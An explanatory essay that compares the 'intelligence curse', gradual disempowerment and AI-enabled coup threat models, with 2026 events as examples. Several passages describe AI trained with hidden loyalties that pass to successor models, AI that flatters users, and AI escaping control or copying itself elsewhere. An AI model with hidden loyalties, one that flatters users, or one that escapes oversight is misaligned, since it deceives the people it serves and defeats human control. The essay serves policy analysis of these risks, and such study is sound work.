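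Duvenaud told Wiblin that a basic income would also make politics nastier. When people create their own wealth, one person's success does not have to hurt anyone else, but if everyone lives off a fixed pot, each group has a reason to argue that another group's way of life deserves less. He conceded that people could also campaign together for a bigger pot. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing to do but protest, he thought governments would restrict their freedoms to avoid collapse. In Oman, though, fear of revolt seems to have produced welfare instead.

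Duvenaud expects elections to be of limited help, because competition with other states will constrain whichever party wins. As a parallel, he said that nobody ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. But Switzerland held votes on the subject in 1962, when voters rejected a ban, and in 1963, when they rejected a proposal to give themselves the final say.

Even if the burden-shifting argument is right, a democracy could pay a basic income for generations, as democracies have done with pensions. But the payments would last only as long as people controlled the state, so they could not replace that control. Drago and Laine largely agree. They suggest constitutional guarantees and a public fund that owns stakes in automated companies, but they also want people to hold power themselves rather than depend on others to grant it.

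Davidson suggested that the state give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so their income would not depend on a new government decision every year. Kulveit had argued that property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. Davidson replied that they already do. That is true, but today's state also needs property owners as workers and taxpayers. Ownership would still help, because seizing millions of investment accounts is harder to disguise than trimming a benefit in an annual budget.

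### How different are the remedies?

Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, while Drago and Laine tell readers they now have a roadmap. Even so, their proposals overlap. Both groups want stronger democratic institutions and AI delegates that represent individual people's views to policymakers, and Drago and Laine credit the delegate idea to Kulveit and Douglas. Duvenaud pointed to Drago's company, Workshop Labs, as one of several promising projects. Drago and Laine also admit that making human workers more productive is not a permanent fix.

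Both groups would restrict AI systems from owning assets. Drago and Laine would also ban them from company boards and executive jobs. The ownership ban should do little economic harm because, as Davidson pointed out, a person can compete just as well by letting AI make money on their behalf. Keeping AI out of executive jobs would do more harm if AI became better than people at them, and countries without the rule would gain an advantage.

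Banning AI systems from owning property would also help more against gradual disempowerment than against the intelligence curse. It would stop wealth from passing to AI systems, but a handful of people could still own nearly everything.

AI delegates have a different weakness. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that could organize a coup or even an effective protest, and he expects the state to keep the most capable models for itself. Delegates might then convey their users' views, as an opinion poll does, without being able to help them oppose the government.

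### Would people see it coming?

If people had capable and honest AI advisers, somebody would presumably ask where things were heading and how to change course. Davidson thought the slow pace would help because people could study the problem as it appeared and use AI to solve it. Only a few countries and companies would have to agree, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish the others for cheating.

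Duvenaud argues that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as they have with world wars. Drago and Laine think AI might eventually make cooperation much easier, but they expect it to replace workers first.

Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. With about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, hundreds of executives and officials would have to cooperate. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, and companies might stop offering AI that makes them look bad, until hardly anyone heard the warning. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still fairly unlikely, partly because companies would want honest AI for their own use.

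Even good advice may make people less independent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a person who consults an AI adviser. In simplified notation, it measures the person's loss as

Loss = V(alone) − E[V(with adviser)]

Here V(alone) is what the person could have achieved at the start without the adviser, and E[V(with adviser)] is what they can expect to achieve as the relationship continues. The model measures both against the person's original goals. Someone who could have reached 60 alone and now expects 45 has lost 15. A benevolent adviser could make the loss negative.

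Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, people can guarantee themselves less by ignoring the adviser. A fixed limit on that influence also limits this part of the loss. But the model leaves out advisers that change what people want, which is the danger Kulveit stresses when discussing culture.

The objection about advisers is stronger against *Gradual Disempowerment* than against the intelligence curse. For all humans to lose power, the people at the top have to make a mistake or fail to cooperate. The intelligence curse could happen even if they get excellent advice, because neglecting everyone else may be in their interest. Everyone else could get excellent advice too, but they might have no way to act on it.

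### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticizes gradual scenarios for leaving out how people would react. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a 2025 paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He objects that the feedback in these papers only makes things worse. In both, people lose their jobs and then their influence, but they never become angry enough to change the outcome.

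Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks today's displaced workers may organize better than they did, because many are highly skilled. He imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy. Feelings about AI could divide people further, as some grow attached to AI companions and others resent AI for limiting their freedom.

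He also doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform. The European Union has stronger labor protections than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies, so AI could spread at different speeds and with different results. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people react to the mere expectation of very advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development. On this view, predicting disempowerment could help prevent it.

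Jedlička is right that the paper contains little about conflict, but his historical examples are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. He does not estimate how likely any of this is, so his critique is a better reason to consider a wider range of futures than to expect a good outcome.

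Some of the criticism also applies to Drago and Laine. In their account of automation climbing the corporate pyramid, unions and public anger mostly just delay it. But they expect countries to fare differently depending on their institutions, and their whole plan assumes people can change course. They also expect surveillance and drones to defeat revolts in autocracies, though nobody has tested that prediction on a whole population.

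One of Jedlička's examples, the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, did win limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios still needed writers. If either argument is right, strikes will become less effective as AI improves, so workers will have to strike before most of them have lost very much.

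## How it relates to AI-enabled coups and power concentration

Strikes can also bring down a government that took power by force. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled, but workers went on strike across the country, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused to give him money. His government lasted less than a week.

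With capable enough AI, Kapp might not have needed any of these people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which the Oxford research group Forethought published nine days before Drago and Laine's series came out. They argue that even dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads some power throughout society, and that AI could end this dependence.

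Drago and Laine share the premise that rulers treat people well partly because they need them. But a coup requires a person or small group to decide to seize power, while the intelligence curse can happen without anyone planning it, as governments and companies respond to a change in their incentives.

### How AI could replace a plotter's supporters

Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. A leader could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems that obey no one else. This might not be illegal at first. Davidson thinks current American law could allow military robots that simply follow the president's orders.

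AI systems could also have secret loyalties. For example, once AI does most of an AI company's research, the chief executive could order it to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and one of them might eventually design the army's drones.

Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. A company that automates its own research first might pull far ahead of its rivals, and its executives could then use millions of copies of an AI strategist that nobody else has.

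Human accomplices can give a plot away. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a plot has a 5% chance of reporting it. A plot that needs 20 people then has about a 36% chance of staying secret, and one that needs 100 people has less than 1%. A leader who needs only AI avoids this risk, unless developers have trained the AI to report such requests, which the report recommends.

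Plotters don't need most of the army either. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. That is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that the army already supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, the army soon does support them. Davidson thought secretly loyal AI in a tenth of the armed forces could be enough, provided the rest did nothing during the crisis.

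### How likely is a coup?

Davidson told Filan that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, but he called the number "very made up" and gave no time frame. He considered a takeover by AI itself about equally likely.

Davidson said a coup would require a couple of somewhat unlikely steps. For instance, someone in charge of an AI company would have to do something egregious, and the technology would have to work. If two steps each had a 40% chance, the chance of both would be 16%. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since a president could also stage a coup, not only a company.

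Davidson also gave reasons for doubt. An army would use hundreds of different AI systems, and it might be very hard to hide a loyalty in enough of them. Armed forces already look for foreign spies, and contractors might notice a suspicious design. He was more worried about China and Russia, where leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power.

There were more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the law. Nobody knows whether an automated army would work the same way, so this history doesn't help much in estimating the probability of an AI-enabled coup.

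### How neglect and coups could cause each other

A coup could be much faster than the intelligence curse. In one of the report's scenarios, a company makes years of technological progress in months and then builds an army of tiny drones. Under the intelligence curse, companies would probably take years to automate jobs from the most junior to the most senior, and the political effects could take decades. But an elected leader can also take over slowly, by packing the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez came to power, and it took another 10 or 20 years to lose nearly all its checks and balances.

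A coup also requires less automation than the intelligence curse. AI loyal to the coup's leaders in part of the army might be enough, so a coup could happen while most people still had jobs and paid taxes.

The intelligence curse could make a coup easier. Davidson and his co-authors, who list Drago's first essay among their references, warn that governments funded by AI companies could become less accountable, as governments funded by oil often are. Citizens would then be less able to resist a power grab. Mass unemployment could also cause turmoil, and past upheavals have made coups more likely.

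A coup could also bring on the intelligence curse by taking away people's votes, which may be their only protection once their work loses its value. Even the ruler's allies would be at risk, because AI could replace them too. But if the coup came before AI could do most jobs, the ruler would still need workers and might keep schools open, as many dictators have.

Davidson shares Drago and Laine's worry about incentives. He told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that countries may no longer need healthy, empowered citizens to stay competitive.

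Drago and Laine write that the intelligence curse could take hold while governments are still working on reforms, through anything from a slowly falling labor share to "an immediate and outright coup". But they are unsure whether AI would make coups easier overall. Plotters would need fewer people to go along with their orders, but software could limit what an AI army may do more strictly than social norms limit human soldiers.

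Robots can make an army harder or easier to misuse, depending largely on who writes their software. An army whose robots need approval from several officers and a judge would be harder to misuse than today's armies, but if the robots obey one person, the same strict control would favor that person.

### Should a few trusted people control AI?

Drago and Laine accept that terrorists could use AI to cause a pandemic and that an AI system could escape human control, but they object to preventing either by putting a few people in charge. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international body to decide who may train models with more than a billion parameters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued for locking down the AI labs and for a single national project. Drago and Laine compare such plans to Lenin's theory that the Soviet state would take control of the economy and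 then wither away, which instead gave Stalin enormous power.

They consider these plans politically impossible today but expect governments to adopt them after some kinds of AI disaster.

Drago and Laine's objection applies better to a national project than to a pause. An agency with the only advanced AI could use it to replace workers and soldiers, but one that only bans companies from training new models has no such AI to use. Employers and armies also still need people while the ban lasts, and Drago and Laine want to prolong the period when that is true. They could reply that someone has to enforce the ban worldwide, and that the enforcer might later exempt itself.

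A single national project would have no domestic rivals to race against, so it could spend longer on safety. It could also guard its models better against foreign spies and against AI systems that try to copy themselves elsewhere. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge these benefits, but they advise governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

Drago and Laine's answer is to build defenses first. They want governments to fund crash programs for defensive technology, modeled on Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the development of Covid vaccines. They also argue that an AI system that escapes control would struggle to take over a world where many people have capable AI.

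They admit that this last argument depends on how fast AI can improve itself. If one system could become vastly more capable than all the others within weeks, spreading AI widely would mostly create more chances for something to go wrong. The defenses also have to arrive in time. If it takes five years to secure old software and two to build an AI that can break into it, that software would be vulnerable to AI attacks for three years.

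Davidson's position is more mixed than Drago and Laine's. He told Filan that so little constrains AI companies and presidents today that a carefully designed national project could reduce the risk of a coup. But he would prefer several companies under strict regulation.

### Sharing AI without releasing everything

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI. Outside auditors would check for these loyalties, and security measures would have to work even against a company's own executives. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person would command enough of it to stage a coup.

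They also want more people to have access to powerful AI, but how many depends on what it can do.

| What the AI can do | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Develop weapons | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it |
| Find and exploit software flaws | First the people who protect critical systems, then others |
| Do AI research | Employees of the AI company and outside auditors |
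| Plan political strategy | The public, where possible |

Drago and Laine favor open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly because these models force AI companies to keep prices down. They worry about an AI worker that costs $20,000 a year, which a company would pay to replace an employee but most individuals could not afford. They don't know whether affordable AI would be enough once richer users could buy even better AI. They say they have found no general argument about whether extra intelligence brings increasing or diminishing returns.

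Open-weight models are a poor fit for the middle rows of the table, because a company can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards. They do help with the last row, because no executive or president can take a downloaded model away.

The two sets of remedies also solve different problems. An AI system that refuses to help with a coup would probably still help a finance minister write a legal budget that closes half the schools. Widespread ownership of shares in AI companies would do little to stop someone who had hacked the army's systems.

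Hadshar explained in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that safeguards against one group misusing AI could make misuse by another group easier. A well-meaning company might secretly make its AI loyal to the company so that it could switch the system off if a government tried to misuse it. Audits would remove that option. Likewise, government oversight makes it harder for a company to stage a coup but could make it easier for officials to abuse AI.

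### What happened in 2026

The coup report had suggested that AI companies write limits into their government contracts, because a government can't change those terms on its own. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which it said contained similar limits, and Anthropic later went to court.

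Anthropic lost the government as a customer, at least for a time, after keeping its terms. Davidson's warning to Filan that several competing companies might be in a weak position to bargain with a president seems to have been fair. Competition makes it harder for any one company to control the government's AI, but it also lets the government buy from another company. This is also a problem for Drago and Laine, who rely on decentralization to keep power in check.

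In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. The company gave access to a few dozen organizations that maintain important software rather than to the public. This closely matched the report's advice on hacking. Drago and Laine also want defenders to get a head start, but in this case a private company chose the defenders.

Open-weight models kept improving too. In January, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, it takes up roughly 500 gigabytes, far more memory than a home computer has, so most people who want to use a model this size have to rent it from someone with a data center. Open-weight models still help keep prices down, but renting one gives people less control over their own AI than Drago and Laine hope for.

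Open-weight models also tend to trail the best closed ones by some months. Although this lag matters little to someone who wants cheap help with work, it could be a serious disadvantage in a struggle for power. Davidson and his co-authors point out that once AI speeds up its own development, a few months could mean an enormous gap in ability.

### Where others place the intelligence curse

Some people sort these dangers by speed. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, puts *The Intelligence Curse* first on the gradual disempowerment reading list in *Pathways to Harm*, a unit of its AGI strategy course. A summary of Kulveit and colleagues' paper comes next. Grouping them this way highlights how people could lose power without anyone attacking them. But students could miss that the curse leaves some people in charge, and that Drago and Laine think it could end in a coup.

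Jedlička similarly distinguishes gradual disempowerment from a sudden takeover by AI. A sudden takeover by people using AI fits neither category.

Others focus on who ends up with power. In April 2025, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours published separate profiles of *AI-enabled power grabs* and *Gradual disempowerment*. By December, Hadshar had broadened the first into *Extreme power concentration*, which covers slower routes as well as coups. 80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration among its "core problems" and gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities". The intelligence curse could fit under either problem, so how important it seems depends partly on which one a reader chooses.

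In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar described three routes to concentrated power that reinforce one another. People could seize power deliberately. Most people could lose their economic value, and with it their bargaining power. And AI could damage people's understanding of the world so badly that they fail to notice what is happening or can't agree on a response.

She imagined a future United States that still holds elections to show how these could combine. Parties use biased AI from large technology companies to help choose their candidates. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best government payments. They are content because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and what the country invests in.

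This scenario is a useful test of Drago and Laine's argument because the government neglects nobody. Spending on citizens could rise every year while their influence disappeared, so someone who watched only public budgets would see nothing wrong. Hadshar's grouping captures this well but makes it harder to tell which route matters most, and she is uncertain about that too. When Qureshi pressed her, she said deliberate attempts worried her more than impersonal forces and were probably what we would face.

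Opinion surveys can blur the same distinctions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" as a single risk, so an expert who fears a dictator and one who fears inequality would give the same answer. The study also estimates the chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, a period that might be long enough for a coup but is probably too short for the intelligence curse to develop fully.

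*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found seven speakers who argued that concentrated AI could enable authoritarian control, and four who said the real danger was social and economic harm, including lost jobs and inequality. Separating these concerns makes it easier to see what each person fears, but it divides the intelligence curse between two categories, because Drago and Laine argue that the economic harm leads to the political one.

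*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) varies its power concentration scenarios by whether someone intends the outcome, whether they have the authority to use AI for that purpose, and whether AI acts without human approval. A coup by a robot army is intended, unauthorized and largely autonomous. Under the intelligence curse, officials could approve each lawful decision without anyone intending the result. Planners could easily overlook such a crisis because it may have no clear starting date.
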